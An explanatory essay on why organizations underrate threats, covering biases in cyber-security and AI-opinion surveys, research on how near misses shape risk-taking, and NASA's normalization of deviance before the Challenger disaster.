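Most surveys of organizations rely on one person to answer for the whole organization. DSIT notes that in small organizations this person is usually a senior manager, who gives a personal view. In larger ones it may be a specialist, who reports an impression of what senior managers think. Every large business in DSIT's sample described cyber security as a high priority for senior management, compared with 72% of businesses overall. Large businesses may well care more, but some security staff may also assume that their bosses share their priorities, or hesitate to tell a government survey otherwise. When a specialist answers, a researcher who compares the survey with an incident log is testing only that person's impression of what senior managers think.

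Respondents also differ from people who don't respond. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of a survey in which half of all crime victims reply but only a tenth of everyone else does. If 5% of the people contacted are victims, victims will make up 21% of the replies. If a larger share of victims replies the following year, the survey can show a rise in crime that didn't occur.

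People who choose to attend an event can answer a survey very differently from a broader group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how attendees at a Harvard University event rated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Their median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% band, while AI researchers in 2023 gave a median of 5% to nearly the same question. The paper lists self-selection, a change in wording, the use of bands instead of free answers, and more than two years of AI progress as likely reasons for the difference.

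Answers also depend on whom the question is about. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 40% of US adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, but only 31% expected a negative effect on themselves. Both answers can be right, because people may expect AI to harm others but not them. Managers may likewise rate a threat lower for their own organization than for businesses in general, either because they are optimistic or because they know their own defences. A company's incident log covers only that company, so the fair comparison is with managers' answers about their own company.

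### Extreme answers and margins of error

A single answer can distort a survey of financial losses far more than an opinion poll, where each person has one vote. In a loss survey, researchers average the amounts people report and multiply by the size of the population. Florêncio and Herley show that if one person among 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, that answer adds $50 to the average and $10 billion to the estimate for a population of 200 million.

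In 2006, two respondents' answers nearly led the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to publish an inflated estimate from its identity theft survey of about 5,000 people. The FTC discarded both answers, one as "not identity theft" and the other as inconsistent with the record, and arrived at an estimate of $15.6 billion. Including them would have added $37.3 billion, more than tripling the total.

Mistakes in reported losses mostly push the estimated total upward, because people can't report a loss below zero but can exaggerate one without limit. Even honest answers can produce an unreliable total when losses are concentrated among a few respondents. The richest 1% of US households held about a third of the country's wealth in the data that Florêncio and Herley used, so a perfectly representative sample of 1,000 would include only about ten of them. Deleting every extreme answer would remove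 true ones that account for much of the real loss. To measure concentrated wealth, the Federal Reserve's survey of household finances added a second sample of 438 wealthy households to its main sample of 3,824. A survey of business losses could likewise add a sample of the firms most likely to suffer large ones.

The British breaches survey's count of crimes also depends heavily on a few respondents. It estimated that UK businesses experienced 5.19 million cyber crimes in a year, based on 511 victims who reported a mean of 19 crimes each. About 5% of those victims reported 100 crimes or more, and they must account for at least a quarter of the total. If the survey's weights are ignored, one more victim with 2,000 crimes would have added about a million to the national figure. DSIT warns that outliers can skew these totals, and this year it stopped publishing the mean cost of cyber crime because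 the figure was not robust.

A margin of error covers only part of this uncertainty. In slides about their paper, Florêncio and Herley invent a survey of gambling winnings in which gamblers are more likely to respond, most of them exaggerate, and one falsely claims to have won $1 million. The estimate is about 2,000 times too high, and the false claim accounts for roughly 95% of it. The reported margin of error could still be ±0.27%, because it allows only for chance in selecting whom to contact.

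A survey's margin of error can be hard for readers to find. In *Statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (March 2026), Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation judged the figures clear and insightful overall, but said that uncertainty was "not communicated as clearly as it should be". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had published confidence intervals, but the regulator found their presentation overly complex and asked the department to state margins of error plainly. For the finding that 60% of charities gave cyber security a high priority, which is based on 530 charities, the margin would be at least four percentage points either way.

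Clearly stated margins of error would also show readers when a survey is too small to detect a change. DSIT writes "consistent" or "in line" when it finds no statistically significant difference, and a hurried reader may conclude that nothing changed. The share of large businesses that trained staff in cyber security rose from 76% to 84%, but the survey reached only 155 large businesses, so the rise was not statistically significant.

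### Wording in surveys about AI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 and gave random groups different versions of some questions to test how wording affects forecasts. The forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, but they varied greatly with the wording. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 when the question was about machines that could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and by 2116 when it was about machines that could take over every *occupation*.

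Since occupations consist largely of tasks, the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues do not know why they were not. Before answering the occupations question, researchers had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Only the tasks question told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

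The form of the answer also had a large effect. Half of the researchers gave the number of years until a milestone would reach a given probability, such as 50%. The others gave the probability that it would happen within a fixed period, such as 20 years. For machines that can do every task, those who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. That difference exceeds the 13 years by which the combined forecast had moved since the 2022 survey. Switching forms between the two surveys could have hidden that movement or greatly exaggerated it.

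*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) shows how the form of a question can affect the verdict on a trend. It compares forecasts that the same group of researchers gave in 2016 and 2019. Their answers for fixed years changed significantly (p = 0.03), but their answers for fixed probabilities showed no sign of a change (p = 0.86). Finding significance in only one of the two does not prove that the wording made the difference, but a team that had used only one form would have reported a firmer conclusion than the full data support.

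Estimates of extinction risk varied less than the dates did. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The choice of average mattered more than the choice of question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the question that the Harvard survey later adapted, so a headline based on the mean would give a figure about three times as high as one based on the median.

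Some survey findings hold even when the question is worded differently. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and members of the public to guess each other's views on when AI systems will have experiences of their own. Each group expected the other to think this likelier, or closer, than it did itself. This was true both when the question gave a date and asked for a probability and when it gave a probability and asked for a date.

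Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent US polls about AI and found similar stability, with more Americans negative than positive in all five. The shares depended on the wording, especially on whether the pollster offered a middle option. In Pew's poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option.

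Keeping the wording fixed also helps show when opinion changed. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked the same question since 2021, when 37% were more concerned than excited about AI. Nearly all of the rise to 52% came between 2022 and 2023, and the figure has hardly moved since. However, the question compares concern with excitement, so people may change their answer because AI has become more useful to them, even if their view of its dangers has not changed.

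Five polls that agree in direction are good evidence that Americans lean negative, but measuring underrating requires survey answers on the same scale as the incident data.

### A survey that could measure underrating

Researchers can compare an organization's incident count with its probability estimate only if both survey questions concern the same precisely defined event, such as an outsider gaining access to customer records.

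Suppose a company reports three incidents of the same type in the last three years. At a rate of one a year, a Poisson model gives a 63% chance of at least one in the coming year. The three incidents could be an unlucky run, but even at a rate of 0.27 a year, at which three or more incidents in three years would happen only 5% of the time, the chance is 24%. If the company puts the chance at 10%, it needs a reason, such as a new defence or far fewer records to protect. Researchers should ask for that reason in a follow-up question before calling the answer an error.

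The person who keeps the incident log should report the number of incidents, and the person who sets the official rating should estimate the probability. The survey should ask for the probability first, because a manager who has just looked up three incidents may adjust the estimate to fit and so hide a gap that affects everyday decisions. It should also ask an open question about the greatest threats before showing any list. If the researchers want to change the wording, they can give each version to a random half of the sample for a year to separate the effect of the wording from a real change of opinion.

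Respondents can still misunderstand questions that ask for percentages. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much less AI progress there would have been over the previous decade with half the funding or half the fall in computing costs, far more than expected answered exactly 0% or 100%, which suggested that some had misread the question. Interviewers should therefore confirm answers at either extreme with the respondent and check unusually large incident counts against the log. The published results should include medians, the full spread of answers and a margin of error for each main figure.

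## How people learn from rare incidents and near misses

Managers who rate a threat rely on their own experience as well as on the incident log. Experience is a good guide to events that happen every week. But when a disaster happens once in a hundred attempts, most managers never see enough attempts to learn how likely it is.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose every flight of a new vehicle has a 1-in-100 chance of ending in disaster, independently of the others. The chance that 24 flights in a row end safely is

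0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79

An accident-free record is the most likely result even at a risk that few passengers would accept. NASA had flown 24 space shuttle missions without losing a shuttle before it lost Challenger in January 1986.

The calculation also works backwards. To find the highest risk that fits a clean record of 24 flights at 95% confidence, set the chance of such a record to 5% and solve for the risk p:

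(1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.12

If the risk per flight were above 12%, 24 safe flights in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of flights gives a quick approximation of that 12% threshold.

| Flights without a disaster | Chance of such a record if the risk is 1 in 100 | Highest risk that fits the record at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 26% |
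| 24 | 79% | 12% |
| 100 | 37% | 3% |
| 299 | 5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.3% |

An operator that wants to show from outcomes alone that its risk of disaster is below 1 in 100 per flight needs about 300 flights without one. Shorter records can still rule out very high risks. If the risk were 1 in 10, 24 safe flights in a row would happen only 8% of the time. But the same record barely separates low risks from moderate ones. If an engineer starts out thinking that 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 are equally likely, 24 safe flights should raise the probability of the lower figure from 50% to just 56%.

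Most operators will also err in the same direction, by underestimating the danger. If a hundred operators each fly 24 times at a risk of 1 in 100, about 79 of them will see no disaster, 19 will see one and two will see more than one. The 21 operators that see a disaster will observe a rate at least four times the true one. The average over all hundred is correct, but each operator sees mainly its own flights.

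### Decisions from experience

In an experiment published in 2004, Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev studied what people do with small samples like these. They asked 100 students to choose between pairs of gambles. Half read a description of each gamble with its probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons. Each press drew one outcome from a gamble, and they could press as often as they liked before making one choice that counted.

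In one choice, the students could accept a certain loss of 3 or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Among those who read the probabilities, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by sampling. Rare gains likewise attracted students who had read the probabilities more than those who had sampled. Students who learned from experience chose as if rare events mattered less than their probabilities warranted.

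Small samples explain much of this result. The typical student pressed the buttons about 15 times, or seven or eight times for each button. If a gamble has a 10% chance of a large loss, a student who draws from it seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing that loss, so many students chose without having seen it. In 2006 Fox and Hadar argued that this sampling error accounted for the result, and that people treated the frequencies they had seen much as they would treat described ones.

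Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) tested that argument in a meta-analysis of more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 participants. They confirmed the gap between description and experience, and found that small samples were its largest cause. A smaller gap remained in studies where the samples matched the true probabilities almost exactly, so sampling error did not fully explain it. The gap was also larger when one option was safe, as with the certain loss of 3, than when both were risky.

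A manager who has seen a rare disaster at its true frequency and still gives it too little weight is underrating it, in the sense used here. If the manager rates it too low because they have never seen one, the problem is too little data. The meta-analysis suggests that this second problem is more common. Organizations can remedy it by pooling records across sites, companies or decades, so that managers can draw on more than their own experience.

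The students in the laboratory could press the buttons without penalty, but when a company samples a dangerous process, each failure may kill people. Companies therefore have good reason to stop sampling early, but they can still learn from near misses if managers recognize them.

### How people judge a lucky manager

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people recognize near misses. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a fictional project manager. Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen later described the scenario in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Harvard Business Review, 2011). The manager, Chris, was in charge of an unmanned spacecraft and, short of time, skipped both a peer review and an investigation of a possible design flaw.

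Each participant read one of three endings. In the success, the spacecraft launched without trouble and sent back its data. In the near miss, the flaw caused a problem soon after launch, but the sun happened to be in a position that still let the spacecraft send its data. In the failure, the flaw caused the same problem, the sun was in the wrong position, and NASA lost the spacecraft.

Participants rated Chris about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after the failure. This is hard to defend as a sensible inference from results, because participants knew exactly what Chris had done, and it was the same in all three versions. They also knew that the near miss differed from the failure only because of the sun. Someone who knows little about a manager can reasonably take a good outcome as a sign of skill, but these participants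 didn't need to rely on the outcome. If anything, the near miss should have lowered Chris's rating below the one after the success, because it proved that the flaw Chris had declined to investigate was real.

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result rather than by what was known when it was made. Baron and Hershey showed it in 1988 with medical decisions, which people rated as worse when the patient died, even though the odds at the time of the decision were the same. Dillon and Tinsley later showed that people tend to judge near misses as successes. If a company's directors reward lucky managers as they reward careful ones, skipping reviews will look like efficiency, and the managers who skip them will be promoted.

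### Near misses and riskier choices

Dillon and Tinsley's other experiments looked at what people do after learning of a near miss. Students operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive it when bad weather threatened its wheels. Their pay depended on how well they did. All of them received data on how likely a failure was. The near-miss group then read an extra paragraph about earlier near misses, which the comparison group did not get, according to screenshots published with the paper.

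The participants with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often and felt that the situation was less dangerous, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish this "felt" risk from statistical risk and suggest that the two come from different mental processes, one based on associations and the other on rules. They present this explanation as speculation, and the experiments provide clearer evidence of the difference between felt and statistical risk than of its cause.

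If near misses change how people feel about a risk but not the probability they assign to it, a risk register that records probabilities as percentages could stay accurate while the people who wrote it take larger risks. Asking managers how concerned they are might reveal the change. Underrating a threat, in the sense of stating too low an assessment, would then be only part of the harm that near misses do, and in some organizations it would not happen at all.

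The rover result applies only partly outside the laboratory. The participants already had failure data, so a few near misses should have barely changed their estimate of the odds. Real managers often have no reliable figure for the probability of failure. Past near misses give them some evidence about it, so it can be reasonable for them to lower their estimate somewhat.

### Disasters that did not happen and disasters that almost did

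Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that near misses can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret them. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different levels of expertise.

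In later work, the group called the first kind of event a *resilient* near miss and the second a *vulnerable* one. The names describe how people interpret an event, and the same event can often be interpreted either way. Suppose a storm blows down a large tree, which lands two metres from a house. The owner can remember that the house came through another storm undamaged, or that the tree would have crushed the bedroom if the wind had blown from the west.

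Dillon writes in *Close encounters* that people find a hazard less threatening after escaping it unharmed, but that visible signs of the harm that could have followed counteract this effect. She believes the escape changes how dangerous the event feels, or how bad its consequences seem, rather than how likely people think it is. This agrees with the 2008 results.

An organization may not be able to prompt action after every near miss just by describing it vividly. People with vulnerable near-miss information take more precautions than people with resilient near-miss information, but they may take no more than people with no near-miss information at all. In *What Kind of Near-miss Was Ebola?*, the risk communication consultant Sandman (2014) interprets the research as showing that the vulnerable version leaves people about as likely to take precautions as if they had heard nothing, while the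 resilient version makes them less likely to. If he is right, vivid reports mainly undo the damage that bland ones cause. That would still be useful, since staff will usually hear about a near miss one way or another.

Professional knowledge of risk offers limited protection against complacency after a near miss. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* summarizes a 2011 study by Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin in which both risk professionals and members of the public behaved less cautiously after flood or hurricane near misses. Some people may be more prone to this than others. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire, developed with 298 online respondents, that measures how strongly a person tends to interpret near misses as signs of vulnerability or resilience. If this tendency is stable, an organization's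 response to a near miss will depend partly on who reads the report.

The wording of incident forms probably also affects what people learn from near misses. When the main fields are "damage: none" and "injuries: none", readers are more likely to see the incident as evidence of resilience. Adding a field for what would have happened if one lucky circumstance had been different helps them also see how the incident could have caused harm.

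### When a near miss is good news

A manager who feels safer after a near miss could fairly object that if something goes wrong twenty times without causing a disaster, perhaps the defences work. Organization scholars have argued for decades over records of this kind. The history of close calls with American nuclear weapons, for instance, can be read as evidence of extraordinary luck or of many layers of protection.

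According to Sandman, safety professionals and other employees interpret near misses differently because of what each group already knows. Both ways of reasoning can be correct. Safety professionals believe they know roughly what share of dangerous events end in an accident, so they take more near misses to mean more accidents to come. Other employees don't know the share, so they take each near miss as a sign that it is small.

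Suppose managers expect five dangerous events a year and think that one in ten will end in disaster, so they expect a disaster every two years on average. The next year brings 20 dangerous events and no disaster. How far they should lower the one-in-ten estimate depends on how much evidence they based it on. The table adds the 20 new events to the old record and assumes that 20 events a year will continue.

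| Basis for "one in ten" | Share expected to end in disaster after the 20 escapes | Expected disasters a year, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 disasters in 1,000 earlier events | 9.8% | 0.5, then 2.0 |
| 1 disaster in 10 earlier events | 3.3% | 0.5, then 0.67 |
| A guess, worth half a disaster in 5 events | 2.0% | 0.5, then 0.4 |

In the top row, the managers should be alarmed because their estimate of the danger has nearly quadrupled. In the bottom row, they are right to feel somewhat safer even though dangerous events have become four times as common, but the 20 escapes justify only a modest drop in their estimate. The break-even point is a prior belief worth about seven earlier events. The objection therefore doesn't hold where the link between near misses and accidents is well known, only where people began with little more than a guess.

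The calculation assumes that all dangerous events are alike and that a constant share of them end in disaster. In practice, what stopped the harm matters more. If an automatic brake stopped a train as designed, the near miss is a successful test of the brake. If the train stopped because the driver happened to glance up, managers learn that the brake did not work, but little else about what would happen next time.

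People can also escape harm because of conditions that later change. Sandman gives the example of two nurses who caught Ebola while treating a patient in Dallas in 2014. Every nurse has broken an infection control rule at some point without anyone becoming ill, and many have learned from this that infection control is forgiving. It is forgiving with most germs, but much less so with Ebola. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes a similar case from aviation. In March 2000, the pilots of Southwest Flight 1455 made a steep, fast approach to Burbank, California. Such approaches had worked before, but the runway was short for a Boeing 737, and the aircraft went through a metal fence and across a street. Investigators thought the accident would probably not have happened on a longer runway.

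Near misses are good evidence of resilience if a known defence stopped the harm, the same defence will be in place next time, the earlier events strained it at least as much as future ones will, and they did not wear it out. Someone in the organization should be able to name that defence, not just say that things have always been fine.

Selection can also make a record look better than it is. Managers whose gambles end in disaster often lose their jobs, and some companies close. The people left to judge the risk have unusually clean records, however high the risk really is.

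Safety professionals also misread near misses. After an accident, investigators search for earlier near misses and almost always find some. Sandman points out that near misses at a tank that exploded were useful warnings only if that tank had more of them than the tanks that did not explode. He also warns against believing that a long run of near misses makes an accident "overdue". If the events are independent, earlier near misses do not change how dangerous the next event is.

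### Forty near-collisions

Near misses are hard to interpret, as data in the Georgetown release show. Analysts used a month of surveillance records from four American airports to count how often aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision.

| Airport | Near-collisions | Aircraft interactions | Near-collisions per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
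| Minneapolis–St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |

None of the four airports had a taxiway collision between aircraft. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) use these figures to ask whether Atlanta is more likely to have a collision or has staff who are more skilful at handling aircraft close together. But Atlanta is not unusual once the counts are divided by exposure. The release gives Atlanta a near-collision rate 31% higher than Minneapolis's, but the counts it prints make Atlanta's rate about 11% lower. Memphis stands out, with almost four times Atlanta's rate. If all four airports had the same rate, the chance of Memphis having five or more of the 40 near-collisions would be only about 1%, or about 4% after allowing for its being picked as the highest of the four.

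The records cannot show whether the controllers were skilful or lucky. After forty near-collisions without a collision, the chance that a near-collision ends in a collision could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the four airports together would have nearly three collisions a month on average, which is inconsistent with years of experience there. It makes sense to combine the near-miss data with the much longer record of actual collisions, and to examine what kept the aircraft apart each time.

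Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission select possible accident precursors from the event reports that power station operators must file, then analyse how severe each one was, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Flirting with Disaster*. They combine the results across plants and share them with the operators. Suppose analysts judge that each of ten near misses had a 1-in-20 chance of becoming a disaster. The expected number of disasters was then 0.5, but there was a 60% chance that none would occur, in which case a manager who counted only disasters would have recorded zero. The 1-in-20 estimate may be wrong, however, because analysts have to derive it from a model of the plant, which can omit the failure that would cause the disaster.

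### Replications and contrary results

Most of the evidence on near misses comes from one group of researchers. Dillon and Tinsley wrote or co-wrote nearly all the studies described above. The group has repeated its main result in several settings and with students, the public, risk professionals and NASA staff. These replications are useful, but they are less convincing than replications by outsiders would be, because the same people designed the scenarios and chose the measures.

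*Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, a study of professional basketball coaches by other researchers, supports the group's findings. Coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a narrow loss than after a narrow win, although a difference of a point or two is almost no evidence of which tactics were better. These were experienced experts with rapid feedback and strong incentives to judge their own tactics correctly, so the bias is harder to dismiss as a product of artificial scenarios.

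A near miss can make people more cautious rather than reassure them. In *Heuristics and Biases in Cyber Security Dilemmas* (2013), Rosoff, Cui and John asked people to imagine decisions such as whether to take a risk with their computer's security. When the options were worded as gains, people reminded of a near miss chose the safer option more often than people who were not. In a second experiment, remembering a near miss led to more caution than remembering a false alarm, but less than remembering a loss of data. These findings are compatible with the distinction between vulnerable and resilient near misses, because participants may have seen a virus they narrowly avoided as a disaster that almost happened.

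An older field study also found limited complacency after a near miss. Dow and Cutter (1998) studied South Carolina residents after Hurricane Bertha threatened them in 1996 but struck North Carolina instead. Dillon reports that the needless evacuations for Bertha played only a minor part in people's decisions when Hurricane Fran approached a few weeks later. Unlike participants in most near-miss experiments, though, these residents received fresh official warnings about the second storm, which may have influenced them more than their memory of the first.

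If researchers call a near miss "vulnerable" whenever people respond with caution and "resilient" whenever they don't, no result could contradict the theory. In the experiments, researchers avoid this by fixing the descriptions in advance and assigning people to them at random. Researchers usually can't do this when they explain real disasters, so a claim that managers ignored a near miss because they saw it as resilient needs evidence of how the managers described it at the time.

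### What airlines learned

Madsen and colleagues used data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007 to test whether organizations learn from near misses outside the laboratory. They used a fixed-effects Poisson regression, a model for counts that compares each airline with itself over time. Lasting differences between airlines, such as size or consistently more dangerous routes, therefore cannot explain the result.

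Airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those that carried no clear warning of serious harm. In the Georgetown release, Madsen adds that airlines improved after a near miss only if it fell into a recognized category and people knew that events in that category had caused accidents before.

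This fits the laboratory finding that people need a reminder of the possible harm. It may also be that regulators and airlines already had written procedures for the recognized categories, so a near miss in one of them would trigger an investigation whatever anyone felt about it. The airlines may also have learned what they could from the other near misses, despite the lack of improvement afterward. Some of those events may have contained little worth learning, and accidents are so rare that a small improvement would be hard to detect.

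Either way, the result suggests that organizations will learn least when they do something new, because they have few recognized categories of near miss and no history of accidents to show which categories are dangerous. Their early near misses may be their most informative, but airlines did not learn from near misses of this kind.

### Safety climate as a remedy

A *safety climate* is the shared impression among staff that their organization values safety, even when that takes extra time or money. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* (2016) examines whether a safety climate helps people notice near misses. The researchers, again including Dillon and Tinsley, used a database of anomaly reports from NASA's unmanned missions. Staff reported near misses at a higher rate when the safety climate was stronger and when more was at stake in the project. The two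 together had an effect beyond what each had alone.

Reporting rates in a database can mislead, because an important project may have more inspectors or more complicated equipment, and so more anomalies to report. The researchers therefore followed up with laboratory experiments, in which both factors they were studying separately made people more likely to distinguish a near miss from a success. This is a better measure than whether people became harsher overall, because an organization gains little if its staff mark down careful managers along with lucky ones.

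Fairly light interventions may be enough to make people more critical of near misses. In *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014) ran three studies with business students and with NASA managers and contractors. Both groups examined near misses more critically after subtle messages that stressed accountability, the importance of the project or the need to avoid risk. Psychologists have often failed to replicate other effects of subtle cues, so these results need confirmation. The studies measured judgements made soon after the message. A safety poster may have less effect after several years, particularly if staff have seen their employer promote someone who ignored it.

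Sandman advises employers who want staff to treat a near miss as a warning to show them how often the behaviour ends in a real accident, if they have the figures, and to explain how close this event came to being one. The figures supply the probability that people lack in his account, and the explanation addresses the feeling of safety that Dillon and Tinsley found. An employer without figures has to say so, and should expect some sceptics to be right that a particular near miss was harmless.

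If safety climate works as the NASA study suggests, an organization that improves it will record more near misses. A director who does not expect this may conclude that the operation has become more dangerous or, worse, may press staff to bring the number down. The director can check whether the rise is mostly in minor events, which would suggest better reporting rather than growing danger.

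## Normalization of deviance at NASA and beyond

After almost every space shuttle launch, NASA recovered the two booster rockets from the sea, and engineers took them apart and recorded what they found. By January 1986 they had inspected 23 pairs, and in 14 of them hot gas had reached rubber seals it was never supposed to touch. On the next launch one of the seals failed, and Challenger broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board.

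The sociologist Diane Vaughan was looking for an organization that had broken its own rules. She recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that NASA at first seemed to have "amoral, calculating managers". But when she read the documents in the National Archives, she found that the managers had consistently followed NASA's procedures. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains how people who follow the rules can still make a disastrous decision. She called the process *normalization of deviance*, in which people repeatedly depart from a safety standard until they accept the departure as normal.

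### From danger signal to launch

Each booster had four stacked steel segments. The joints between segments were called *field joints*, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, sealed each one. Putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from the rings. Similar rings sealed the joint at the nozzle. The designers expected the rings not to erode at all.

Vaughan describes a cycle of five steps, which NASA repeated for years. The events of early 1984, as the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident recorded them, show one full turn:

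1. A danger signal appears. After flight 41-B in February, engineers found burned primary rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint.
2. Officials acknowledge it. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, opened a problem report.
3. Engineers review the evidence. Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches (2.3 mm). In a laboratory test, a ring with simulated erosion of 0.095 inches still sealed.
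4. Officials accept the risk. Marshall recorded that the damage was "not a constraint to future launches", and NASA headquarters approved the next flight on the same reasoning.
5. The shuttle flies. Flight 41-C lifted off in April and returned with another eroded ring.

In the next cycle, engineers compared the new damage with the 0.090 inches from the last review, not with the original requirement of no erosion. They now treated damage below 0.090 inches as confirming their prediction, so it made them more confident. Because each review started from the last accepted result, the standard loosened without anyone having to argue for it.

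The size of the safety margin depended on the numbers used to calculate it. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, told the Commission that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, while the worst damage to a field joint had been 0.053 inches, a ratio of about 2.4. But the flight reviews had compared the largest erosion Thiokol thought possible, 0.090 inches, with the 0.095 inches that a ring had survived, a margin of less than 6%. Measured against the original design, there had been no margin since the second flight.

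### The O-ring record

The table follows the Commission's list of damage to the field and nozzle joints. It leaves out the fourth flight, whose boosters sank.

| Flights | Damage found | Explanation given | What NASA then accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-1 (April 1981) | None | | No erosion expected |
| STS-2 (November 1981) | Field joint ring eroded by 0.053 inches | Holes in the putty | More flights, without reporting the damage at the top-level review |
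| STS-3, STS-5 | None | | |
| STS-6 (April 1983) | Heat on primary rings in both nozzle joints | Gas path through the putty | More flights |
| STS-7, 8 and 9 | None | | |
| 41-B (February 1984) | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Gas jets through holes in the putty | Erosion up to 0.090 inches |
| 41-C, 41-D (April, August 1984) | Erosion in nozzle joints; heat or erosion in field joints | As before | As before |
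| 41-G, 51-A | None | | |
| 51-C (January 1985) | Gas past the primary rings of two field joints; first heat on a secondary ring | Exceptional cold | A condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| 51-D (April 1985) | Erosion in nozzle joints | As before | More flights |
| 51-B (April 1985) | Primary nozzle ring eroded by 0.171 inches without ever sealing; secondary eroded by 0.032 | A weak leak test had missed a bad seal | More flights, with a stronger leak test |
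| 51-G, 51-F, 51-I (June–August 1985) | Erosion or heat in nozzle joints | Gas paths through the putty | More flights during work on a redesign |
| 51-J (October 1985) | None | | |
| 61-A, 61-B, 61-C (October 1985–January 1986) | Nozzle erosion on all three; gas or erosion in field joints on two | As before | As before |

In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains that the signals were sometimes mixed, sometimes weak and finally routine. They were mixed in the early years, when several clean flights followed each damaged one and engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. The clean flights were weak evidence of a fix, because if each flight had a one-in-four chance of damage, three clean flights in a row, like those after STS-6, would happen 42% of the time without any repair.

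Vaughan calls a signal weak if its cause seemed unlikely to return. Flight 51-C damaged more field joint rings than any earlier flight, but it followed an extraordinary cold spell, and engineers thought such weather would not soon recur. By 1985 damage was routine. It appeared on nine of the last ten flights before Challenger, and engineers had come to expect it.

The increase in O-ring damage was probably real. Engineers found damage on two of the first eight flights they could inspect and on 12 of the next 15. If the chance of damage had been constant, an increase at least this large would happen less than 2% of the time. Better detection is an unlikely explanation, because engineers had examined the rings from the start.

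Part of the increase came from NASA's safety test. Before launch, technicians pumped air between the two rings to check that they sealed. At low pressure, putty could hide a faulty ring, so NASA raised the pressure in stages. The higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, and hot gas later passed through them and burned the rings. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as the pressure increased.

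Mulloy and a Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, both told the Commission that they had known about this effect. They had knowingly accepted more erosion in return for better evidence that the rings were seated properly. This trade may have been sensible, but it doesn't fit the idea that the limit drifted without anyone noticing. Normalization helps explain why they could make the trade, since any erosion was a failure under the original standard.

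The hardest result to explain away was the nozzle ring from 51-B, which had eroded by nearly twice the supposed maximum of 0.090 inch. Engineers opened that joint only in late June 1985, after another shuttle had flown. Mulloy argued that the limit applied only to rings that sealed, and that the stronger leak test would now catch those that could not. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, it should also have been suspect for the field joint. Marshall placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle, but Mulloy could waive it, and he did so for every later flight.

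NASA also had grounds for confidence. The joint resembled one on the Titan III, a military rocket that had flown more than a thousand pressure joints without a failure. But at 95% confidence, a thousand successes rule out only failure rates above 0.3% per joint. The shuttle had six field joints, so even if they were as good as the Titan's, that record was compatible with a failure on nearly 2% of flights. George Morefield, an engineer who had brought up the Titan's history, told Mulloy in March 1984 that he thought the shuttle's joints were more likely to fail than the Titan's.

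By the summer of 1985, the O-ring problem met most of the conditions for an underrated threat. Damage had become more frequent and more severe. NASA's own list of critical parts gave loss of the vehicle and crew as the predicted result of a field joint leak, and since late 1982 it had stated that the secondary ring might not act as a backup. The missing condition was a numerical estimate, because reviewers decided the risk was acceptable without stating how likely they thought a leak was.

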